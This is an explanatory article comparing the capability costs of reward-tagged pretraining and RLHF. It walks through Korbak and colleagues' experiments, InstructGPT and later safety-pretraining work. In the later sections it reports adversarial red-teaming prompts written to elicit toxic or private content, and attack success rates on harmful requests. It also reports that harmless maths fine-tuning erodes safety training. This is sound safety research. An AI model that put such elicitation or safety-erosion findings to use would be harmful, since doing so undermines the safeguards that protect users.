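# What Reward-Tagged Pretraining Costs in Capability, Compared with the RLHF Alignment Tax

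## The two methods and what counts as a capability cost

Reward-tagged pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both train a language model to produce text that people prefer. Tagging changes the text the model first learns from, while RLHF retrains a model that has already learned from ordinary text. Either method can make the model worse at tasks that have little to do with the preference, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension. Researchers call that loss the alignment tax.

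### Putting a preference into pretraining

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pretraining is the long first phase of its training. Developers feed the network a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The statistical name for the standard version is maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), because training maximizes the log probability of the text:

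$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}(x)=\sum_{j}\log \pi_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x_j$ is a token of the document $x$, and $x_{<j}$ is everything before it. The formula is the same for text that people like and text that they don't, so training rewards the model as much for predicting an insult as for predicting a line from an encyclopaedia.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried several ways of building a preference into pretraining. All of them need a reward function, which is a classifier, rule or model that scores how well a text satisfies the preference. They used a toxic-comment classifier for offensive language, a detector that relies largely on pattern matching for private data such as phone numbers, and an automatic style checker for Python code. The reward function scores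 every segment of the training text, where a segment is a sentence of prose or a line of code.

The next step depends on the method. The example here is an invented three-sentence document, with a preference against insults. GOOD and BAD stand for control tokens, which are special vocabulary items that never appear in ordinary text.

| Method | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | The council met on Tuesday. Only an idiot would trust this mayor. The budget passed by two votes. |
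| Filtering | Nothing, if the document's average score falls below the threshold. |
| Reward-tagged pretraining | GOOD The council met on Tuesday. BAD Only an idiot would trust this mayor. GOOD The budget passed by two votes. |

The filtering that Korbak and colleagues used is crude because it keeps or removes whole documents. It removes two harmless sentences about the council along with the insult, but it would keep the same insult in a long and otherwise polite document. They also held the amount of training fixed, so they trained the filtered model on the remaining documents more than once.

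Tagging throws nothing away. The training objective is still next-token prediction, with the control tokens as part of the sequence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x)=\log \pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\ldots)$$

where $c^i$ is the tag in front of segment $x^i$. The "Cond" is for conditional training, the other name of the method: the model learns what text looks like given that it is good, and what text looks like given that it is bad. To generate, the developer starts the model off with the "good" token and sets the probability of the "bad" token to zero, so that the model can't switch over halfway. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences without a tag, to keep the model used to plain text.

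Penalizing objectives keep the low-scoring text but lower its weight or probability. They matter mostly as points of comparison.

### Adding the preference afterwards

RLHF starts from a finished pretrained model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the classic description of the method, explains how OpenAI used a three-step pipeline to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a set of models the largest of which had 175 billion parameters.

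1. **Supervised tuning.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward model.** The contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the researchers trained a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The gap between the numbers for two responses is an estimate of the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other.
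3. **Reinforcement learning.** The tuned model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the tuned model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, and a model that chases its score too hard ends up with text that scores well and reads badly. So the third step includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of step one. The measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they part. The full objective is

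$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{pretraining text}}\left[\log\pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

In the first term, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model from step one, and $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the model in training. The log ratio, averaged over responses, is the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The second term is pretraining replay, which mixes some ordinary pretraining text back into training to limit forgetting. The coefficient $\gamma$ controls the amount of replay, and setting it to zero removes replay entirely.

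### Where "alignment tax" comes from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than RLHF on language models, and at first it was about time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that an aligned advanced AI takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing. The entry's text, *Aligning adds time*, proposes that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than a rival that cuts every corner, or two more years if that is less. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, Yudkowsky originated the idea and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, popularized the term. The alignment community still uses the term broadly, and LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry includes developer time, extra compute and decreased performance.

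The narrower meaning of "alignment tax", a measurable loss of performance in a language model, goes back to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They didn't coin the phrase, and they didn't use RLHF in their measurement. Instead, they compared test results with and without a prompt that made the model behave like a helpful assistant. The next year, Ouyang and colleagues used the term for the drops they saw on public benchmarks after RLHF, and most machine-learning papers have used it that way since.

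*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) has the definition as a formula:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}})-\Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

$\Phi$ is the score on a suite of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model, and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the same model after safety training. If a model scores 60 before and 57 after, the tax is 3 points. If it scores 62 after, the tax is minus 2, which does happen. The pretrained model is the usual baseline, but others are possible. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), for instance, includes a comparison with a second model that got the same amount of further training without the alignment data.

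### What the tests measure

The formula leaves $\Phi$ open, and a good deal hangs on it. Five benchmarks come up again and again:

- **LAMBADA** tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.
- **GLUE** is a suite of text classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers normally fine-tune the model on each task before testing it.
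- **HumanEval** tests whether a model can write code that solves a stated problem, and runs the code against test cases.
- **MMLU** is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, from history to medicine.
- **GSM8K** is a set of grade-school maths word problems that take several steps.

The measured alignment tax from the same training can vary widely between benchmarks. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a method with adjustable alignment strength. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 on Qwen2.5-7B lowered its MMLU score by 2.1 points, from 71.4 to 69.3, and its GSM8K score by 16.7 points, from 82.2 to 65.5.

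Averages have the same weakness. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) is a small study of direct preference optimization, a relative of RLHF that trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Over eight runs, the average loss was about half a point on an extraction task, 3.5 points on a task with JSON output (a structured data format) and 30 points on a routing task. The mean of the three is around 11 points, which is far from the loss on any of the tasks.

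Some researchers count more than test scores when they measure capability costs. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) includes reasoning scores, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and output diversity in its list of costs. Less varied output is a cost to somebody who wants twenty different story openings, but it isn't evidence that the model has got worse at maths, so it seems better to treat the two separately.

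### Lost knowledge, lost access and plain expense

Suppose a model answers a chemistry question correctly before alignment training and fails it afterwards. The training may have overwritten the parameters that produced the answer. Or the parameters may still encode the answer, but the model now refuses, hedges, or replies in a form that the test marks as wrong. Both cases lower the score by the same amount, so the alignment tax formula doesn't distinguish between them. The difference matters a lot to developers, because a better prompt may fix the second problem but only more training will fix the first.

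*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers rough tests for distinguishing forgetting from suppression. It classifies a failure as forgetting if the original model succeeds and the tuned model fails completely, and as suppression if careful prompting or a few worked examples bring the ability back. The guide uses "alignment tax" only for suppression, but most papers use the term for both. The first test is weak by itself because the original model would succeed in either case. The second is more informative, but mainly when the ability comes back, since the tuned model then probably had it all along. If the ability doesn't come back, the model may still have it but need a prompt that nobody has tried.

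Askell and colleagues found that the formatting of LAMBADA passages changed the scores more than their assistant prompt did. Changing the format doesn't remove anything the model has learned, so a lower LAMBADA score doesn't necessarily mean lost knowledge.

The first case is slightly different for pretraining methods, because a model that never saw a filtered document never learned its contents, so it can't have forgotten them. It can only be compared with another model trained on the full text. GLUE is useful here because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, fine-tuning a model on a task before testing it shows what representations it learned in pretraining, whereas LAMBADA and HumanEval depend on what it outputs without fine-tuning. A tagged model that did badly on LAMBADA but well on GLUE would be more likely to have trouble using its knowledge than to lack it.

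The remaining kind of cost doesn't show up in the scores. Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, wrote an essay around the start of 2023 called *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. It separated performance taxes from development taxes (researcher time, compute, and pay for human labellers) and from the time that alignment adds before deployment. The distinction has since appeared in academic work such as *Code Red!* (2025), a paper on the harmfulness of language models in programming tasks.

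RLHF took little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation). Supervised tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining total. The demands on people and time were larger. Leike guesses that InstructGPT's whole development cost 5–20% as much as GPT-3's, though he calls this estimate pretty rough, and he says the pipeline took about nine months the first time.

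Tagging needs no contractors if a suitable classifier already exists, but the reward function has to score the entire pretraining text. Korbak and colleagues argue that this takes little compute because the scoring model can be much smaller than the language model. That is plausible for large models, but in their own toxicity experiment the classifier and the language model each had 124 million parameters. The developer must also choose a preference before pretraining begins, and changing it later means scoring the text and training the model again.

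Leike also suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation an aligned model needs to get back to its old score. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one every time, the tax is 100%. He thinks even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Few studies of either method report results this way, so the comparison has to rely mostly on benchmark scores.

### What is in dispute

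Korbak and colleagues concluded that tagged models tend to be as capable as models from standard pretraining. Some studies of RLHF found clear capability losses, while others found none. Comparing the two methods raises three further questions.

1. **Are the two costs comparable?** The baseline for a tagged model is a separate model trained from scratch on the same text without tags. The baseline for RLHF is usually the same model at an earlier stage. Korbak and colleagues did try reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left those runs out of the paper because the results weren't competitive with supervised tuning.
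2. **Does keeping undesirable text preserve knowledge?** The argument for tagging over filtering is that a model can learn something useful from a bad sentence without learning to write one. How much it learns, and whether the text is worth keeping for that reason, is an empirical matter.
3. **What happens on untagged tasks?** These are tasks that have nothing to do with the preference behind the tags, or that reach the model with no tag in front. A maths problem put to a model whose tags are about insults is one of them, and so is most of what people use language models for.

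## The view that tags leave ability almost intact

The evidence that tagging reduces ability only slightly comes mainly from the 2023 experiments of Korbak and colleagues, on models that were tiny even for the time. They write in their abstract that conditional training "maintains the downstream task performance of standard LM pretraining". Their results roughly support this for models trained on prose, but not for models trained on code.

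### Models, text and rewards

All the models have 124 million parameters and the same architecture as the smallest GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Korbak and colleagues started each one from random weights and trained it on 3.32 billion tokens, the recommended amount for a model of this size under published scaling laws. The prose came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public collection of varied text, and the code from 1.5 million Python files on GitHub. By the common estimate of about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, each run took about 0.03 petaflop/s-days, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

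Six objectives and three preferences gave them eighteen pretrained models to compare. Each preference had its own reward:

- For offensive language, the reward of a sentence is minus its probability of being toxic, according to a public comment classifier called Detoxify.
- For private information, it is minus the number of detected items per character.
- For Python style, it is minus the number of violations per character of PEP 8, the language's style guide.

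The best possible reward is therefore zero. For privacy and code, the threshold for the "good" tag was exactly zero, so one detected item or one style violation made a segment "bad". For toxicity, a sentence counted as good only if the classifier assigned it a probability of being toxic below 0.00056, or about 1 in 1,800.

These thresholds are strict, and "bad" text in these experiments includes a lot of decent text. Many harmless sentences presumably fail the 1 in 1,800 threshold. The privacy detector looks for names of people, places and organisations as well as phone numbers and passwords, so it should flag "Paris is the capital of France". A model that learned nothing from "bad" segments would miss much of what it could learn from the Pile.

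### The six objectives

A document $x$ can be split into segments $x^1, x^2, \ldots$, where $x^{<i}$ is everything before segment $i$. Standard pretraining maximizes $\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i})$, the same sum as before but grouped by segment. Each of the other five objectives changes this sum.

**Filtering** sets the whole sum to zero for a document whose average reward is too low:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x)=\mathbf{1}\big[\bar R(x)>t\big]\,\log \pi_\theta(x)$$

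$R$ is the reward, $\bar R(x)$ is its average over the document's segments, and $t$ is a threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the average is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because tags work on single sentences or lines rather than whole documents. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, which includes these experiments, Korbak (2024) calls this an "unfortunate mismatch" and explains that a model trained on documents with sentences cut out would have needed further changes before it could generate full documents.

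**Conditional training** adds a tag $c^i$ in front of each segment. By the chain rule of probability, its objective splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x)=\sum_i\Big[\log \pi_\theta(c^i\mid c^{<i},x^{<i})+\log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid c^{\le i},x^{<i})\Big]$$

The left-hand term trains the model to guess whether the next segment will be good or bad. The right-hand term is standard pretraining with the tags as extra context. Every token of every segment counts at full weight, including those in an insult. Among the other methods in the study, this is true only of standard pretraining.

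**Unlikelihood training** treats good segments in the standard way and pushes down the probability of bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x)=\sum_{i\,\text{good}}\log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i})+\alpha\sum_{i\,\text{bad}}\sum_j\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(x^i_j\mid x^{<i},x^i_{<j})\big)$$

The expression $\log(1-p)$ is largest when the model gives the token no probability. It is about $-0.1$ for a token with probability 0.1 and $-2.3$ for one with probability 0.9, so the penalty is heaviest on the tokens that the model predicts most confidently. These are often grammatical words, so in the sentence "Only an idiot would trust this mayor", the objective lowers the probability of "an" and "would" as well as "idiot". The coefficient $\alpha$ scales this penalty and was 1 for toxicity and privacy but 0.01 for code.

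**Reward-weighted regression** keeps every segment and gives low-scoring ones less weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x)=\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i})\,\exp\!\big(R(x^i)/\beta\big)$$

A segment with reward zero has weight 1, and the weight shrinks as the reward falls. A small $\beta$ makes it shrink quickly.

**Advantage-weighted regression** compares the reward with what one would expect from the text so far. The model gets an extra output layer, $V_\theta$, which predicts the segment's reward at each token. The difference between the actual and the predicted reward, $A(x^i_j)=R(x^i)-V_\theta(x^i_j)$, is the advantage, and it replaces the reward in the weight:

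$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x)=\alpha\sum_{i,j}\log \pi_\theta(x^i_j\mid x^{<i},x^i_{<j})\,\exp\!\big(A(x^i_j)/\beta\big)-(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}\big[V_\theta(x^i_j)-R(x^i)\big]^2$$

A polite sentence in the middle of an abusive thread gets a higher reward than predicted, so its weight is above 1. The squared term trains the reward predictions, and $\alpha$ here sets the balance between learning to predict text and learning to predict rewards.

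### Why the cost might be small

There is a theoretical reason to expect tags to be gentle on a model's knowledge. Korbak describes a tagged model as an approximation to

$$p(x\mid \text{good})\propto p(x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution of ordinary internet text and $p(\text{good}\mid x)$ is the chance that the scorer would call $x$ good. For two possible continuations $a$ and $b$, it follows that

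$$\frac{p(a\mid\text{good})}{p(b\mid\text{good})}=\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}\times\frac{p(\text{good}\mid a)}{p(\text{good}\mid b)}$$

Suppose $a$ is "water boils at 100 degrees" and $b$ is "water boils at 50 degrees". A toxicity classifier should score both about the same, so the last factor is about 1 and the model's odds of giving the true answer over the false one are about the same as they would have been without tags.

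The same equation shows where the argument fails. Under the privacy preference, "the capital of France is Paris" competes with "the capital of France is a large city", and the vaguer sentence gets the better score. The model may well have learned the answer and still be less likely to give it. The equation also assumes a perfect approximation, but a network with 124 million parameters has limited capacity and uses some of it to learn what bad text looks like and when to expect it. Only measurement can show how much ability the model loses as a result.

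### Less toxicity, at some distance from GPT-3

Tags reduced the unwanted content they targeted. Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and scored them with the classifiers and rules used in training. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the standard model and 0.0011 for the tagged one, a roughly thirteenfold drop. They also had InstructGPT write prompts meant to elicit unwanted content over ten rounds, each building on the prompts that had worked best. After the last round, the tagged models still scored up to ten times better than the standard ones on toxicity and privacy, though their scores had worsened with every round. Detoxify supplied both the toxicity tags and the final toxicity scores, so some of the improvement could come from text that Detoxify wrongly scores as less toxic.

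Their main measure of general ability was the KL divergence from GPT-3. They took 4,096 samples $x_n$ of GPT-3's own writing, each up to 64 tokens long, and computed

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT-3}},\pi_\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)}{\pi_\theta(x_n)}$$

A model scores well if it gives a high probability to the kind of text that GPT-3 writes. GPT-3 was far more capable than any of the small models, so resembling it is probably a good sign. For the code models, a 12-billion-parameter Codex model, a relative of GPT-3 for programming, took GPT-3's place. The measure did pick up serious failures such as repetitive text.

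KL divergence from GPT-3 doesn't directly measure lost ability, and it has an obvious bias, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3 learned by standard pretraining and sometimes writes insults. A model trained to avoid insults gives those samples a low probability and gets a worse score, even though it is no less able. They report very similar results with InstructGPT as the target, which is some reassurance because human feedback had shaped InstructGPT.

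Tagging gave the best balance between satisfying the preference and staying near GPT-3. It was the only one of the five methods on the Pareto frontier for all three preferences, meaning no other method beat it on both measures at once. Filtering left the models furthest from GPT-3 on privacy and code. The two weighted objectives improved the preference scores only slightly and still left the models far from GPT-3.

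### GLUE and LAMBADA

Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned each prose model on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark and averaged the scores. The figures after the plus-minus signs are standard deviations across three fine-tuning runs.

| Objective | GLUE, toxicity models | Batch size | GLUE, privacy models | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 72.1 ± 0.74 | 64 | 72.1 ± 0.66 | 64 |
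| Tagged | 71.4 ± 0.60 | 64 | 72.5 ± 0.91 | 64 |
| Filtered | 71.0 ± 0.47 | 64 | 71.4 ± 0.55 | 64 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 ± 0.39 | 64 | 72.9 ± 0.61 | 64 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 ± 0.83 | 1024 | 72.7 ± 0.41 | 64 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 ± 1.57 | 1024 | 70.1 ± 2.29 | 64 |

A network of the same design with no pretraining scored 53.4 after fine-tuning, so standard pretraining on 3.32 billion tokens added about 19 points. The toxicity tags reduced that gain by 0.7 points, or roughly 4%, and the privacy tags did not measurably reduce it. For comparison, OpenAI's own GPT-2 of this size scored 76.0.

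On LAMBADA, which needs no fine-tuning, the tagged models were slightly more accurate than the standard ones for both preferences. Korbak and colleagues show this result in a bar chart without figures, so the exact difference is unclear. Most of the other methods lost accuracy, especially on toxicity.

Unlikelihood training did very badly on LAMBADA in the toxicity experiment, but in the privacy experiment it matched standard pretraining and had the highest GLUE average. The weight of the penalty can't explain the difference, because $\alpha$ was 1 in both experiments. The strict toxicity threshold may have marked more ordinary sentences as bad than the privacy detector did, in which case the toxicity model was learning to give a low probability to a lot of ordinary English. That model was by far the hardest to provoke into offensive replies, but it was also worse at predicting what comes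 next in a normal passage.

The tagged models also wrote slightly less varied text than the standard ones, judging by the spread of words over 2,048 samples, but none of the methods made the output collapse into repetition.

### How solid is the word "maintains"?

The toxicity models' scores on some tasks changed more than their average did. Here are the scores on each task, with the standard model from the privacy experiment for comparison.

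| GLUE task | Standard (toxicity) | Tagged (toxicity) | Filtered (toxicity) | Standard (privacy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 33.8 | 33.4 | 29.9 | 32.0 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.0 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 79.6 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 78.1 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 76.3 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 77.2 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
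| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 77.9 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 78.4 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 84.0 | 84.3 | 84.8 | 84.9 |
| RTE (a smaller test like MNLI) | 59.3 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 59.3 |

Tagging lowered the MNLI score by 1.7 points and the MRPC score by 2.1 points. These losses are real by the paper's own measure of uncertainty, since the error bars on MNLI are only 0.28 for the standard model and 0.17 for the tagged one, and those on MRPC are 0.39 and 0.18.

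Those error bars, though, cover only random variation in fine-tuning. Pretraining the same model again with a different random start would also change its scores a little. The two standard models give a rough idea of how large this noise is, because they had the same architecture, learning rate and batch size, and were trained on text from the same collection. Their MRPC scores differ by 1.5 points, so a 2.1-point loss on that task is much weaker evidence that the tags do harm. Their MNLI scores differ by only 0.5, so the loss on MNLI looks more like a real but small effect of the tags.

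The reward-weighted privacy model gives another indication of how noisy the scores are, though Korbak and colleagues don't remark on it. They used $\beta=10$ and counted the reward per character, so a 100-character sentence with two names has a reward of $-0.02$ and a weight of $\exp(-0.002)$, or 0.998. Even one detected item in every ten characters would lower the weight only to 0.99. Training this model was therefore almost the same as standard pretraining, with the same learning rate and batch size, yet it scored 70.1 and the standard model scored 72.1. Unstable fine-tuning probably explains much of the gap, since the privacy model's STS-B score alone had a standard deviation of 5.4. But if two models can differ by two points after nearly identical training, the 0.7-point difference between the tagged and standard toxicity models could easily be chance. These experiments could also have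 missed a real loss of about a point.

Korbak and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings for each GLUE task by trying them on the standard toxicity model, then used the same settings for all the other models. This favours standard pretraining, and settings chosen for the tagged model might have narrowed the gap a little.

Tagging leads filtering by even less than standard pretraining leads tagging. On GLUE, the toxicity models average 71.4 with tagging and 71.0 with filtering, but the whole difference comes from CoLA, a grammar test on which scores are low and vary a lot between repeats. Without CoLA, both models average 76.9. Any evidence in these results that tagging preserves more ability than filtering therefore depends on that one test.

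### The two weighted objectives had far fewer updates

The most striking GLUE results are the weighted objectives' scores of 66.0 and 58.2 on toxicity. The hyperparameters suggest a more ordinary explanation than that weighting text by its reward badly damages a model's ability, so the scores may not show that tagging is a remarkable improvement. Korbak and colleagues don't discuss this explanation.

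The batch size is the number of text sequences a model processes before each update to its parameters. For toxicity, the two weighted objectives used a batch size of 1,024, and everything else used 64. The configuration of *goofy pasteur*, a standard run on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also uses 64. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with the larger batch size received one-sixteenth as many updates. With GPT-2's usual sequences of 1,024 tokens, they received about 3,200 updates instead of about 51,000.

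The weights also seem too mild to have lowered the GLUE score by 14 points. With $\beta=1$ and rewards between $-1$ and 0, the reward-weighted objective gives every sentence a weight between about 0.37 and 1. Even the most toxic sentence in the Pile counts more than a third as much as a harmless one, and the great majority of sentences have a weight close to 1. The mild weights do explain why the method barely reduced toxicity.

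Two other facts fit the explanation. On toxicity, the reward-weighted and advantage-weighted models had the same small number of updates, but the advantage-weighted one had twice the learning rate and scored almost 8 points higher, as one would expect if neither model had finished learning. On privacy, where every objective used a batch size of 64, the advantage-weighted model scored 72.7, slightly above standard pretraining, and the reward-weighted one came within two points of it.

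None of this is conclusive. Korbak and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size for each objective from the same set of options, based on training loss, so they must have had some reason to prefer a batch size of 1024. Perhaps the weighted objectives were unstable with small batches. The privacy experiment also differs from the toxicity one in its rewards and, for both weighted objectives, in $\beta$. A toxicity run with a batch size of 64 would settle whether batch size explains the weighted objectives' low scores. Until somebody does one, those scores are poor evidence of how much penalizing text reduces capability.

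The problem doesn't affect the comparison between tagging and standard pretraining, because the two used matching learning rates and batch sizes for each of the three preferences. It only makes tagging look less exceptional, since some of the other methods were probably undertrained.

### Code is the exception

Korbak and colleagues tested the Python models on HumanEval, using pass@10 and pass@100, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 10 or 100 attempts. The preference methods trailed standard pretraining by more than they had on prose. Only filtering matched standard pretraining, and only on pass@100. Filtering and both weighted objectives matched or beat tagging, which had been the best alternative on prose, and unlikelihood training did worst.

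This is the clearest evidence in the paper against the claim that tags maintain ability. On code, KL divergence was a poor guide to what the models could do, since filtering moved the model further from Codex than any other method did, yet the filtered model solved the most problems of any model trained on a preference.

Tags about whitespace and line length may have made the model worse at programming on HumanEval because of how the test worked. In training, almost every line of Python had a tag in front of it. When Korbak and colleagues sampled code to check its style, they let the model write a "good" tag before each new line and deleted the tags afterwards. For HumanEval, they put one "good" tag at the start and then blocked both tags, so the model had to write whole functions in a format it had hardly ever seen. If that is the cause, the model has kept its ability but can't fully use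 it under those conditions. The remedy would be to let it write its tags, but they don't report a HumanEval run that did this.

A tagged model may also train on less actual text than a standard one, if the tags count towards the fixed budget of 3.32 billion tokens. The loss would be small for prose, with one tag per sentence, and larger for code, where lines are short.

Chance could play a part here as well. The reward-weighted code model used $\beta=10$ and a reward per character, so by the same arithmetic as before, its training was close to standard pretraining with a slightly higher learning rate. It still scored lower than the standard model on HumanEval. The paper shows the HumanEval results only as bars on a chart, so readers can't tell exactly how far the tagged model fell short.

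### What it costs to score the text

Scoring the corpus takes compute even if the finished model loses no ability. Korbak and colleagues argue that developers need to do this only once, because they can reuse the scores for many training runs. Korbak published a toxicity-scored portion of the Pile online as *pile-detoxify*. In his thesis, he adds that developers can reduce the compute needed for scoring by distilling the scoring model (training a smaller model to copy it) or by storing its parameters at very low precision.

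They don't measure the compute needed to score the corpus, but a rough estimate is easy. Running a text through a network takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training on it. In the toxicity experiment the classifier was as large as the language model, so scoring the corpus once would have added about a third to the compute of one training run. That is a lot, but the share shrinks for larger language models because the classifier doesn't have to grow with them. With the same classifier, scoring would add less than 2% once the language model has a little over two billion parameters, and about 0.6% at 7 billion. For comparison, fine-tuning InstructGPT took roughly 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

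Those figures depend on a small classifier being good enough. It probably is for detecting insults, and checking Python style doesn't require a neural network. But a scorer that favored true statements over false ones would have to know a lot about the world, and if it had to be as large as the model in training, the extra compute would be back to a third.

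## Whether the result holds in larger models

Korbak and colleagues' models had 124 million parameters and were too weak for most of the tests that researchers use now. Those tests can't show whether tagging harms a skill, such as solving maths word problems, that a model never had. Scale could change the result in either direction. A larger network has more room to learn what bad text looks like alongside everything else, which should reduce the capability lost to tagging. But it also has more skills to lose, and GLUE wouldn't detect the loss of most of them.

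The most direct test would be to train two large models on the same text, one with safety tags and one without, and compare them on general benchmarks. None of the later studies discussed here reports exactly this comparison, so there is only indirect evidence that tags still reduce capability only slightly in larger models.

Google's PaLM 2, a commercial model from May 2023, is an early example of tagging in a large model. Google added control tokens for toxicity to a fraction of the pretraining text, and claims in the *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (2023) that they allow control over toxicity without affecting other capabilities. That agrees with what Korbak and colleagues found on prose. But Google hasn't released a version trained without the tokens, or even PaLM 2's parameter count, so outsiders can't check the claim. Tagging only a fraction of the text should also make any loss of capability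 smaller.

### A harm tag at 1.7 billion parameters

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as Korbak's. They followed the published recipe for SmolLM2, a family of small open models, with a mixture of educational web pages, code and maths. Two classifiers scored the web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score.

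Tagging was one of four changes Maini and colleagues made to the data. They also used a language model to rewrite moderately harmful text so that it explained the dangers, to turn the worst text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and to turn those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

Maini and colleagues used only a harm tag, instead of the "good" and "bad" tokens of 2023. They inserted it at random positions inside flagged text, rather than in front of a segment, and never in safe text. They added tags equal to up to 5% of the text's length, so a flagged passage of 200 tokens could have up to ten.

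The model learns to predict these tags just as it predicts words. If it did so perfectly, the probability it gave to a harm tag at any point would be roughly

$$p(\tau\mid x_{<t})\approx 0.05\times p(\text{flagged}\mid x_{<t})$$

where $\tau$ is the tag and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. A prediction close to 5% means that the passage almost certainly belongs with the flagged text, and a prediction close to zero means that it looks harmless. The model thus becomes its own safety classifier, and a developer can read the result at every step without ever letting it write a tag. Maini and colleagues also tried tagging 3% and 10% of positions, but 5% gave the safest model.

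This design may reduce general ability less than the older one because it leaves safe text exactly as it is in standard pretraining. An ordinary test question without a tag therefore resembles text the model was trained on.

To use the tag, Maini and colleagues changed how the model generates text. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers (beams) at once and extends the most probable ones. Their version, Safe Beam Search, adds a filter:

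1. Extend each of the $k$ partial answers with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, compute the probability that the next token would be the harm tag.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest probability of a harm tag.
4. Keep the $k$ most probable answers among the rest, and repeat.

Safe beam search needs at least twice as many passes through the network as ordinary beam search. It must start with at least $2k$ candidates for $k$ to remain after the filter's cut, and the model has to process each one to compute its tag probability. Ordinary beam search processes only the $k$ candidates it keeps.

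The decoding method might also lower the quality of harmless answers. It discards half of the candidates even when all of them are harmless, and in that case the tag probabilities are all tiny and their order may mean very little. The discarded half could include the best next step in a maths solution. The effect may be small in practice, but only a benchmark run with this method would show whether it is.

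### What the tag did for safety

The main safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. Before any fine-tuning, it was 44% for the standard model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After instruction tuning that included examples of refusal, all the models had rates near zero. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The problems are harmless, but training on them tends to undo a model's safety training, and the differences between the models came back.

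| Training | Attack success after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Standard pretraining on raw data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these plus harm tags and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |
| Standard pretraining, with harm tags only in fine-tuning | about 30% |

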